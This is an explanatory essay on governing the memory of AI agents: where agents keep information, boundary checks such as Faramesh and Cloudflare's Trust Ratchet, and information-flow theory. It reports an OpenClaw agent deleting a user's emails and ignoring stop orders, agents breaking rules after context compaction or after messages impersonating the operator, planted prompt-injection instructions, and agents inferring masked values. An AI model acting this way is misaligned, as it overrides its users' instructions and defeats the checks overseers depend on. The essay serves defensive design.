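# Governing the memory of AI agents: why checks at the boundary do not reach what an agent already holds

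## What an agent retains and where it is kept

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools, use the results and continue a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do office work. Many agents keep information from one conversation to the next in note files, databases and search indexes. Governing that memory means deciding what an agent may save, who may benefit from it later, and how to remove it.

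Most security controls around agents act on requests. A file server checks whether a person may open a file, and a permission rule checks whether an agent may send an email. When an agent answers from something it read last week and still holds, there is no request for either control to check. Engineers and researchers have proposed four ways to address this: enforce rules only where the agent acts, keep its memory in a store whose rules it cannot alter, attach labels that follow the information into whatever the agent makes from it, or have the agent retain less. All four depend on where the information is stored, which is usually in several places at once.

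### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, so earlier text is available to it only if something supplies that text again. The harness does this. It is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and saves its state. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The term is new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, presents its account of the harness as a synthesis of recurring patterns, not a closed definition.

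Nearly all of an agent's memory is on the harness side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three kinds: the context window for the short term, a scratchpad for work in progress, and a database or index for the long term. Ordinary software handles all three, so whoever runs the harness can in principle inspect and restrict them.

The context window is the text a model can read in a single call. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's own response in that text and distinguishes all of it from the training data. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation so far, the contents of files the agent has opened, the output of commands, standing instructions and saved notes. A session is one conversation with its own context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the history of earlier ones, so anything the agent carries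 over has to be loaded from elsewhere.

### One note, from writing to retrieval

Suppose all the staff in an office share one AI assistant. On Monday a manager lets it read a salary file, and it saves the note "the Leeds pay band tops out at £62,000". Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that gives Claude a directory of files to use across conversations, and shows call by call how such a note is stored and retrieved.

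The model first generates a text request to create a file at a certain path, with the sentence about Leeds as its contents. The developer's application carries out all file operations, so at this point the note exists only in the context window. The same interface has commands to view, edit, rename and delete files.

The application then saves the file. The path in the request is only a prefix, which the application maps onto real storage, such as a separate directory for each user or keys in a database. That mapping, a small piece of the developer's code, determines who shares the note. If the office assistant has one directory for everybody, all its users share the manager's note as soon as it is saved. Anthropic also leaves the screening of content to the developer. Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory files, but for a stronger guarantee Anthropic recommends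 a check that strips such data before the application writes the file.

Retrieval happens in a later session, whose context window contains nothing from Monday. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing any work. The model requests the list of files, receives their names and sizes, and requests the contents of one that looks relevant. The application returns the text as a tool result, which puts the sentence about Leeds in the context window along with the user's question. The model can then use the sentence in an answer, copy it into an email or include it in a new note. No step in this session accesses the salary file, so the server that controlled access to it on Monday has no request to check.

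Other harnesses retrieve memory without a request. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index to its self-written notes at the start of every session, whether or not the task calls for them. Systems with larger memories search for entries that resemble the current question. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an entry into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute (when the entry shapes a plan or a tool call), share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The survey separates them because a bad entry can get in during one phase and do damage in another, days or weeks later.

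### The places where information persists

Monday's figure may well be stored in other places besides the note. The table shows the usual arrangement for each place, though products differ in the details.

| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live context | The model, on every call; the user sees the conversation but often not the rest | The harness, which assembles it afresh for each call | The harness, or the user by starting a new session |
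| Compaction summary | The model; people only where the provider returns readable text | Whoever runs the summariser | The developer, by leaving it out of later calls |
| Note files | The agent, other sessions with the same store, and anyone who can open the storage | The agent, if it has write access, and people with an editor | The same parties, though old versions may remain |
| Vector index | Software with permission to search it; people can read the stored text but not the numbers | The indexing software | The operator, separately from the original |
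| Knowledge graph | Software and people with database access | The software that extracts facts, and the operator | The operator, who must find every link made from the fact |
| Checkpoints and logs | The operator, anyone with access to the disk, and the agent when it resumes | Normally nobody; the harness adds to them | The operator, or an expiry rule |
| Model weights | Nobody directly, though a prompt may draw a fact out | Whoever trains the model | Nobody, as a single entry; the trainer can retrain |

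Closing a session can leave its contents on disk. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the user's machine, and its command for clearing a conversation starts a new session without deleting the old one. With a harness of that kind, Monday's transcript would contain whatever the assistant read from the salary file, and anyone with read access to the directory could open it. Checkpoints similarly let an agent resume after a crash, wait for an approval or undo a bad edit. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, distinguishes this working state from durable knowledge. It gives the example of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, which keeps the checkpoints for one thread of work apart from the stores that serve many threads. Although the two usually need different retention rules, a salary figure can be read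 as easily in one as in the other.

Compaction makes a copy that can be harder to inspect. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, a summary replaces the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a system in which Claude writes the summary on the server, although a developer can supply a different prompt or run a separate summariser. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", which the developer passes from call to call without being able to check it for the Leeds figure. Summaries also drop detail, and a mistaken conclusion can survive in one after the supporting material has left the context, as AAIF points out. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can be set to prompt the model to save important information to files just before compaction, so filling the context window can lead to new permanent notes.

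Note files are the easiest place to inspect because people can open and correct them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes two kinds in Claude Code, instructions that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. AAIF warns against storing the two without a clear distinction, because something the agent inferred can then be mistaken for an approved rule.

Hosted stores add controls on top of files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, each with read-only or read-write access, and the file system rejects writes to a read-only store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read and a writable store for each user. The documentation also says that developers can attach a store only when a session begins and cannot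 remove it from a running session, even if they want to withdraw the information in it. Deleting an entry leaves its earlier versions in the store's history, where they can remain for 30 days after they were written unless someone redacts them.

A vector index stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that places it close to passages with similar meaning. A search for "recruitment costs in Yorkshire" might therefore find the Leeds note even if the two share no words. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, here a link from Leeds to a pay ceiling of £62,000. Some graphs, such as Graphiti, are designed to keep past relationships with their dates. If the ceiling rose to £65,000, a graph of this design could keep the old figure available for questions about the past. In both the index and the graph, software creates each entry from other text, and deleting that text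 does not by itself delete the entry.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls the knowledge in them parametric memory. A typical agent does not change its weights as it works, so the Leeds figure would enter them only if someone fine-tuned the model on the office's transcripts. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines fine-tuning as further training of a model that has already had its main training. Some research systems keep memory in a form between weights and files. Lin and colleagues describe one, MemT-1.0, in which each update changes a matrix of numbers while the trained weights stay fixed. Correcting a fact there takes much more work than editing a line of text, because it requires evidence that links particular updates to what the system later recalls.

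### What happens on Wednesday and Friday

The manager loses access to the salary file on Wednesday. On Friday, a colleague who isn't authorized to see the file asks the assistant for a hiring budget.

Access control is the set of rules a system uses to decide who may read, change or delete something. The rules apply to principals, the people or systems on whose authority something happens. The manager and the colleague are both principals, and the assistant may be one too. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats an agent as a principal with limited authority and a defined life cycle. On Monday the assistant read the file on the manager's authority. On Friday it is working on the colleague's authority, and the text of its note is the same for both principals.

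A boundary check is a rule that software outside the agent applies when a request, tool call or message passes between the agent and another system. Sharma and Shah put the boundary at the interface between an agent's outputs and their real effects, such as file writes and network calls. After Wednesday's change, the file server will refuse the assistant if it asks for the salary file on the manager's behalf, as intended. The change does not affect the note, because the note is a derived copy, which is something made from an original and stored separately from it. Summaries, embeddings and graph links are also derived copies, and Lin and colleagues add that a single item can leave traces in logs, shared stores and audit records. Measurement is needed to establish how well anyone can control what an agent retains outside a store.

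Software could connect the note with the file if the note had provenance, a record of where an entry came from and who or what wrote it. Anthropic's hosted stores supply part of this record. Their log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records who performed the operation. An auditor could trace the note to Monday's session this way, but might not be able to tell that the number came from the salary file. Lin and colleagues ask for a fuller record that traces an entry back through every summary and merger to the original write.

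Suppose the assistant finds the note on Friday and budgets £186,000 for three new posts at the top of the Leeds band. It has not quoted the note, but the colleague can work out the top salary by dividing by three.

It seems clear that the colleague may not use the note, since the colleague could never have opened the file. The manager's case is harder. She saw the figure legitimately and may well remember it, but after Wednesday the assistant would be giving her information from a file that someone has decided to close to her. Lin and colleagues propose a test on a very similar case, in which a project assistant records a restricted configuration for a collaborator who then keeps access, loses it, or loses it and regains it. The last variant is meant to catch an assistant that keeps refusing after access has been restored.

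Whether the assistant should have saved the note at all is a separate question. The manager was entitled to the file on Monday, and the note may have been accurate and useful to her. A rule based only on her permission would have allowed the assistant to save it. Adding a check on who shares the directory might have prevented that, but she would then have had to open the file again next time.

Deleting the note takes one command, but the figure may remain in Monday's transcript, a compaction summary, an index entry and an old version in the store's history. The colleague's budget is another derived copy, and it is stored outside the assistant.

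## The case for enforcing rules only where the agent acts

The first of the four views restricts the office assistant's actions and leaves its notes alone. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, starts from the observation that "inference produces information, whereas execution produces consequences". A refund or a deleted email is harder to undo than a bad plan. On this view, rules belong between an agent's proposal and its effect, and Fatmi holds that guarantees there are "sufficient to govern real-world side effects without constraining upstream reasoning".

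Checking an agent's reasoning would catch trouble earlier, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give a reason to doubt that anyone can do it reliably. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of any documents as a single sequence, and applies the same computation to all of it. A heading that marks a passage as coming from the operator is also text, so an attacker can write one into a document. They conclude, as a theorem, that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, some text has a non-zero probability of making the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction.

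They only sketch the proof, and a non-zero probability may be very small. They also accept that training can lower the rate of successful attacks, but they object to relying on it when someone is searching for an attack that still works. Database engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when attackers typed database commands into ordinary input fields. The lasting remedy was to send commands and user input through separate channels, so that the database no longer interpreted user input as commands.

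That leaves a check outside the model. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Supporters want the check to be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rules and circumstances always gets the same answer. Even if the assistant held a false note or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, the check would still refuse a forbidden payment.

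### How Faramesh authorizes an action

Suppose the office assistant proposes to email the hiring budget to an outside recruiter. Faramesh, which Fatmi's company makes, puts a program between that proposal and the mail server.

The program first parses the proposal, keeping the parts that affect execution and discarding the model's explanation and reasoning. It then rewrites what remains in a standard form with fixed fields: the person on whose behalf the agent is acting, the system, the operation, the object, the parameters, how far the effects could reach, and the context. Agents phrase the same action in many ways, and a rule that depended on the phrasing would be easy to evade. In Fatmi's example, a plain sentence about deploying a payments service to production and two tool calls with different field names all produce the same standard form. The program then computes a hash of this form,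 a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes.

Next comes the decision, which Fatmi writes as a function:

d = B(A, P, S)

Here A is the action in standard form, P is the set of policies in force, and S is the relevant state of the system, such as money already spent or approvals received. The result d is permit, defer or deny. The office might have a policy that defers any email to an outside address until a person approves it. Approval only changes S, and the program then evaluates the action again, so every action passes through the same function. If a policy is missing or the program fails, there is no permit and the email stays unsent.

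The program then adds the decision to a log, with a hash of the action, the policy version and a hash of the state. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, which exposes later tampering. An auditor can use the log to replay old actions under new rules. If the office tightened its email policy on Wednesday, it could see which of Monday's emails the new policy would have stopped, without running the assistant again or sending anything.

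Finally, the mail tool accepts the request only with a signed permit for that exact hash. If the assistant changes the recipient after approval, the hash no longer matches and the tool rejects the request. Permits can expire, and an operator can revoke one before it is used, but revoking it afterward does not undo the action.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one ordinary workstation with synthetic requests. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and none of a million duplicate requests caused an action to run twice. These figures come from the prototype's maker, and one is puzzling. Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation and attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced. But Fatmi defines coverage so that it falls below 1 only when actions run without a valid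 permit, so the figure is hard to reconcile with a check that no action can bypass.

Checking only where the agent acts has several limits. A deterministic decision needs stable inputs, and a model's reasoning varies from run to run, so Fatmi excludes reasoning, prompts and internal state from the standard form. As a result, the program cannot check whether the agent understood its task. If a request was vague before the program standardized it, the program cannot recover the missing meaning. Circumstances can also change between the decision and the action. Preventing this completely would require locking everything the decision depends on, which Fatmi rejects because it would block other work. Human approval also brings back some of the variation that the design removes elsewhere.

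The guarantee also holds only if every route to an effect passes through the check. It does not cover hidden side effects of a tool, a tool that ignores permits, or an administrator who misuses privileged access. It does not cover the quality of the policies either, so the program will enforce a bad rule as consistently as a good one.

Fatmi also claims that no other architecture is sufficient, after comparing Faramesh with identity systems, logging, protocol checks and software that coordinates agents. The general proof is weaker than it looks because it requires deterministic authorization over actions in standard form, so a design without a standard form fails by definition. The individual comparisons are more persuasive. A password or key establishes that the assistant may use the mail server, but not whether it may send this particular email, and a log records the email only after it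 has been sent.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Fatmi leaves policy writers to decide which facts count as state. In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, state includes what the agent has already accessed, and that history can only reduce what the agent may do next.

Under this design, each task has its own permissions. Before the task starts, software takes an approved template and keeps only the permissions that both the person starting the task and the agent service have. It then applies the data owner's rules. Nothing can expand the resulting permissions during the task. The agent's credential expires no later than the task does, and it works only with a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the AI model never receives. Someone who stole the credential from a log could not use it without that key.

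Enforcement happens in two places. The harness checks each tool call, including arguments such as the recipient of a message. The network limits which destinations the agent's traffic can reach, which matters if a program the agent started opens its own connection. Under Silverlock, the two should fail independently where possible, so that a bug in the harness would still leave the network rule in place. But both rely on the same record of the task's permissions, so the agent has to stop if that record is unavailable.

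Silverlock calls its mechanism for shrinking permissions the Trust Ratchet. A policy lists in advance the events that trigger it, such as reading a protected file, and the permissions that each event removes. When the file server returns protected data, the harness withholds it from the model until both the harness and the network have switched to the narrower permissions, cancelled work begun under the old ones and acknowledged the change. Lost permissions return only in a newly authorized task. Protected data brought into that task must have a classification at least as strict as before, unless an authorized step lowers it.

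Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. The agent is allowed to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team. Because the report is protected, the ratchet closes the routes to the processor and to support before the model sees the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries, the harness blocks it. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same address. The agent can still post the summary, but only in a fixed format for status and totals, with no free text that could carry account details.

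Of the designs that check actions, this one takes the most account of what an agent knows. Before a task starts, the policy evaluates any memory restored into it. If the task has unclassified inputs, it starts with restricted permissions or does not start. The notes must therefore be classified beforehand, using labels on memory entries.

Silverlock reports no tests of the design and acknowledges its limits. Data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through an output format that allows too much. A broad ratchet will also refuse harmless work. A more serious problem for the office is that the model assumes each task runs under one authority, fixed before it starts, but the office assistant serves both the manager and the colleague. Silverlock suggests either separate runs for each person or limiting the assistant to the permissions they share,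 and acknowledges that both make a shared assistant less useful.

Bhattarai and Vu propose a design called Trinity, which has a gate much like Fatmi's. The model chooses from a finite list of action types and fills in typed parameters. A function outside the model takes the action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". Trusted code then turns an allowed action into a real tool call, so the model never writes the call. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can cause a denied action if the function is correct and every action passes through it. The result follows almost directly from these two conditions, and the difficult part is meeting them.

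In addition to the gate, Trinity separates the parts of the system that read untrusted material from those that execute actions, and it labels information, including what the agent writes to memory. It evidently does not treat a check on actions as enough by itself. Trinity also distinguishes authorization from safety in general, since someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

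### What happens to rules kept inside the agent

The best evidence for this view is what happens without an outside check. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue said the compaction had lost her instruction.

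The Meta executive told her OpenClaw agent to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on until she ran to the computer. The accounts all rely on her posts but differ on the damage. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

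The cause isn't fully settled either. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed one. Compaction also cannot explain why the agent ignored later orders to stop. Under either explanation, a policy that held every deletion until she approved it would have worked, provided the agent had no other route to her mail.

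*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete email, told it to suggest deletions and wait, and compacted its context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted email in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. Those 13 are the stronger evidence for an outside check, because the agent had the instruction in its context and deleted email anyway.

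The inbox test used a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, but summaries also lost instructions in a larger set of tests with several summarizers, keeping an average of only 17% of the users' constraints. Retention depended heavily on length. On one set of agent transcripts, it was about 90% when the researchers compacted 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the text grew.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often lost rules lead to forbidden actions, using 1,323 episodes with models from seven families. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent broke it. Each model's figure in each column is based on 27 episodes.

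| Model | Rule visible | After compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

The last column is included because most of the requests were normal ones that only a company rule forbade. The missing rule, more than the length of the conversation, seems to have caused the violations. Agents never broke the rule when a judge model found it in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the rule was cut from the summary, and never did after Chen put the rule back.

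GLM's good result in the table comes from its summaries. In a separate test on company rules, GLM broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. An office that chose an assistant because it follows rules could therefore lose that benefit by having a different model write the summaries.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general norms such as not destroying production data, which models often follow anyway. Chen used aggressive compaction, which probably raised the overall figure. With summaries of up to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke 7%. With summaries of up to 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%.

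These results do not by themselves show that rules must be enforced on actions, because a harness can fix much of the problem by preserving its rules better. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which many harnesses leave out of compaction. The increase was 50 points for a rule in a user's message and 45 for one in a memory entry. Copying the rule back word for word after each compaction added about 47 tokens and returned violations to zero for all seven models. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of constraints by storing them separately from the summary.

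But a restored rule is still text that the model has to interpret. When Chen added a message that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the restored rules, agents broke the restored rules in 17% of episodes. Adding a note that conversation could not override the rules lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator's authority has to come through a channel separate from the text the model reads. Bhattarai and Vu make a similar argument on theoretical grounds.

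Chen's scoring software read the agent's final tool call and looked for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company or a purchase above $100. Much the same code would have blocked the violations it counted if it had run as an outside check before the call instead of after it.

Many rules people give their agents are harder to express that way. Wang and colleagues sort the rules into five types: rules about actions, what information the agent may reveal, how it reaches an answer, which of several acceptable answers it should prefer, and the form of the output. A check can hold back a deletion until Yue approves it. But the proposed action may not show whether the agent followed an instruction about how to reach an answer, or that a hiring budget came from a note the colleague was never allowed to use.

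## Why a check at the boundary misses what the agent already holds

A check on the assistant's actions would let the colleague's hiring budget through. This weakness is general, and a little notation shows what causes it and which checks avoid it.

### Two histories, one action

Let m(t) be everything the agent retains at step t, and let x(t) be new information that reaches it, such as the contents of a file. Memory then changes according to

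m(t+1) = U(m(t), x(t))

U covers every kind of update, from saving a note to summarizing an old conversation. When a request q(t) arrives, the agent's action is

a(t) = P(m(t), q(t))

Here P stands for the model and its harness together, not the policies in Fatmi's formula. Monday's salary file is one of the x's, and by Friday it can affect the action only through m.

Now suppose a check decides from the proposed action, the principal s(t) and the rules in force r(t):

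d(t) = C(a(t), s(t), r(t))

A check at the boundary takes the action, the principal and the rules as inputs, but not the agent's memory. Its supporters want it to be deterministic, so the same inputs must always produce the same decision. If two different memories lead to the same action for the same principal under the same rules, the check therefore has to treat them alike, even if only one of them contains protected information.

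Suppose the check covers every call the office assistant makes, including calls to its own notes. Its log for the week would look like this:

| Day | Proposed action | On whose authority | Relevant rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Read the salary file | Manager | The manager may read it | Permit |
| Monday | Save a note | Manager | The assistant may write to its notes | Permit |
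| Wednesday | None | None | An administrator closes the file to the manager | None |
| Friday | Read the notes | Colleague | The assistant may read its notes | Permit |
| Friday | Save a budget of £186,000 | Colleague | The colleague may write to the folder | Permit |

Every decision follows the rules of its day, and Friday's entries never mention the salary file.

In a second office, the assistant might have taken the £62,000 from a published salary survey. Friday's entries, including the total, would be the same in both offices. A check based only on those entries can either permit both budgets, which discloses the protected figure in the first office, or refuse both, which blocks harmless work in the second.

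An auditor with the whole log could tell the two offices apart, because Monday's entries differ. But the auditor could establish only that the assistant once opened the salary file, not that the budget depended on it, since an assistant that had read both the file and the survey might have used either.

### From controlling access to controlling flow

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without it passing the data to the program's owner. He assumed that access control already worked, so the program could read only what the customer gave it, and listed the ways it could still leak. First, a program with memory can collect the data, wait for its owner to call it, and hand the data over then. It could also write to a file its owner can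 open, or encode the data in the customer's bill. The most obscure leaks use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as changes in the computer's workload that another program can measure.

Lampson began his solution with the rule that "a confined program must be memoryless", meaning that it must keep nothing from one call to the next. He thought most systems of the time could easily enforce this. A memoryless program that could not call any other program would leak nothing, but he considered such isolation impractical, so he let it call programs that the customer trusted or that were themselves confined.

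The office assistant breaks the rule about memory by design, and its "owner" in Lampson's sense is whoever asks the next question. Lampson's remedy for intended channels, such as the bill, also fits the assistant poorly. He wanted the customer to determine their contents in advance, as a company does with a purchase order. Lecture notes from Purdue University report that Steven Lipner, replying to Lampson in 1975, thought storage and intended channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, unlike covert ones. But the assistant's intended channel is a free-text answer, and nobody can specify its contents before asking the question.

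Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, replaced the ban on memory with a rule about where information may go. Most access controls, she observed, govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that information can take afterwards. In her model every file, variable and user has a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. An operator, ⊕, combines classes. Anything computed from two inputs belongs to the lowest class that both inputs may flow into. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and puts it in b, the model requires

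class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

A program's output must be at least as restricted as the data it was computed from, whatever the computation. Multiplying a salary by three does not lower its class, so the colleague, who may not have the salary file, may not have the budget calculated from it either.

Denning described this as separating the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. The manager had the right of access on Monday, but an ordinary file permission does not record whether an assistant acting for her may pass the figure on. Denning's model also offered a way around Lampson's ban, because a program whose flows are controlled can safely keep whatever is not confidential. She still thought a practical system needed access control as well. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, similarly distinguishes permissions in current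 systems, which limit the tools and resources an agent can use, from provenance and run-time rules, which help determine whether a particular action should proceed.

What counts as a flow still needed a definition that someone could test. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave one based on what users can observe, and called it noninterference. Take any sequence w of commands from all the users of a system, and delete every command that came from a group G. The group does not interfere with another user u if, for every possible w,

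output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands

To apply this to the office, we would delete the manager's commands, including the one that made the assistant read the salary file, and run Friday again. If the colleague then receives a different budget, the manager's commands interfered with what the colleague sees. With a language model, the comparison would need many runs because the same input can produce different outputs.

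A boundary check cannot make this comparison because it observes only the run that happened. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that this limit applies to every mechanism that monitors a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism has to judge each run by itself, but whether information flows from x to y depends partly on the values y would take in other runs. To tell whether the pay ceiling influenced the budget, the check would need to know whether the total would have been £195,000 if the file had given the ceiling as £65,000, but the log records only the actual total of £186,000.

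Schneider concluded that no mechanism of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that forbids information flow. His result is stronger than the argument from two histories because it applies even to a monitor with a complete record of the steps so far. It does not rule out enforcing a stricter policy that also prevents the flow.

### Four ways the link is lost

Paraphrase is the simplest way around such a check. The assistant could write "just over sixty thousand", give a monthly figure of £5,167, or multiply the figure by three, and a search for "62,000" would find none of these. Engineers at the data company Redpanda ran into this limit with a boundary that checks an agent's calls and edits what tools return to it. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) call masking patterns in free text "best effort" and accept that their boundary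 cannot police the agent's final prose.

An agent can also infer a protected fact without ever reading it. Suppose one report, open to everyone in the office, lists four people at the top of the Leeds band, and another gives their combined pay as £248,000. The agent can divide the total by four to get £62,000 without using the salary file. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that when agents query company databases, a series of legitimate queries may disclose something that no single query would. This also happened in Redpanda's tests. Four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context, and in a separate trial the agent used the number of rows left after filtering to work out what the boundary was hiding.

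The classical models help less with inference than with paraphrase. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information. Denning's model can cover some cases if someone anticipates them. In her example, a database puts names in one class and salaries in another, so a name together with its salary belongs to a combined class with its own rules. But combining a class with itself gives the same class, so if both office reports are classed as "internal", anything the assistant works out from them is also classed as "internal".

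When the assistant's principal changes, the link between the note and the authority used on Monday is lost, even if the assistant repeats the note word for word. The note does not record whose authority that was, so Friday's check covers only what the colleague may do. Redpanda's boundary identifies the agent behind each call and applies the rules for that agent, which works well for an agent with one job. Millstone and colleagues say their goals cover the exchange between agent and tool, "not information the model learned elsewhere".

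Finally, the rules may change after the agent has read something. Goguen and Meseguer handled changing permissions, including revocation, with a conditional form of noninterference, in which the condition on each command depends only on the commands before it. Their test therefore deletes what the manager does without permission after Wednesday but keeps Monday's read, which was permitted. An assistant that still used the figure on Friday could pass. Whether a permitted read should lose its influence when the permission ends is a separate policy decision that designers must specify. Leaving the old information in place can also defeat checks on tools. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that retrieved a withdrawn policy. While the policy stayed in context, a guardrail on dangerous commands was "statistically indistinguishable from no defense".

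### Influence without disclosure

In all four cases somebody learns something they should not. Memory can also change what an agent does without revealing anything, and the entry responsible may be neither secret nor false. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes agents that let a retrieved memory affect their behaviour when no current request calls for it. Retrieving the right documents does not prevent this, because the problem arises after retrieval. According to the survey, proving what a skill (a packaged procedure for an agent) can reach also does not prove that the stored information behind its settings had the authority to determine those settings.

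Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's memories affect the tool settings it chooses. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent with memories of a user's private life carries out a professional task. In one, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. It has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation when merging a large product catalogue, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose "quick".

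The researchers ran each scenario five times with no memories, five times with neutral ones and five times with biased ones. They measured the share of important settings that moved from their no-memory value toward a worse one. Across eight models, the average share was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. Part of this effect came from wording, since some memories shared terms with the tool. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

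The effect also persisted when three memory frameworks handled storage and retrieval. The frameworks often saved a remark as a general instruction, without its personal context. In the notation above, U had removed the information P needed to identify the memory as irrelevant.

Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 tools on 288 public servers for settings of this kind. It flagged 608, about 10%, as susceptible. In a random sample, the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one example, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a software project public even though it contained code subject to health-privacy law. The researchers had copied the tools' descriptions into a test environment, so no real project was exposed.

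These figures measure how susceptible the models are to drift, not how often they drift in ordinary use. The researchers revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and did the same for the sampled tools. They did not estimate how often real users have such memories. All eight models are older than the current leading ones.

A boundary check has difficulty catching these errors because the tool accepts every one of the bad settings. An administrator could write a rule against making regulated code public, and it would have stopped that call. A rule against "quick" validation is harder to write, because that setting is right for some merges, and the call is the same whether a user asked for it or the agent drifted. Changing what reaches the model helped but did not fully solve the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of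 degraded settings from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the original scenarios. On 50 harder cases, where judging relevance took some reasoning, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### Where the argument fails

The argument from two histories works only if a harmless history could plausibly lead to the same action as a harmful one, and sometimes none could. If an outgoing message contains a customer's 16-digit account number or a password, the agent almost certainly got it from a protected source, and a check can search for it. A round salary figure is much less distinctive. Blocking every "62,000" would stop budgets based on the salary survey and still miss £186,000, which is three times that figure.

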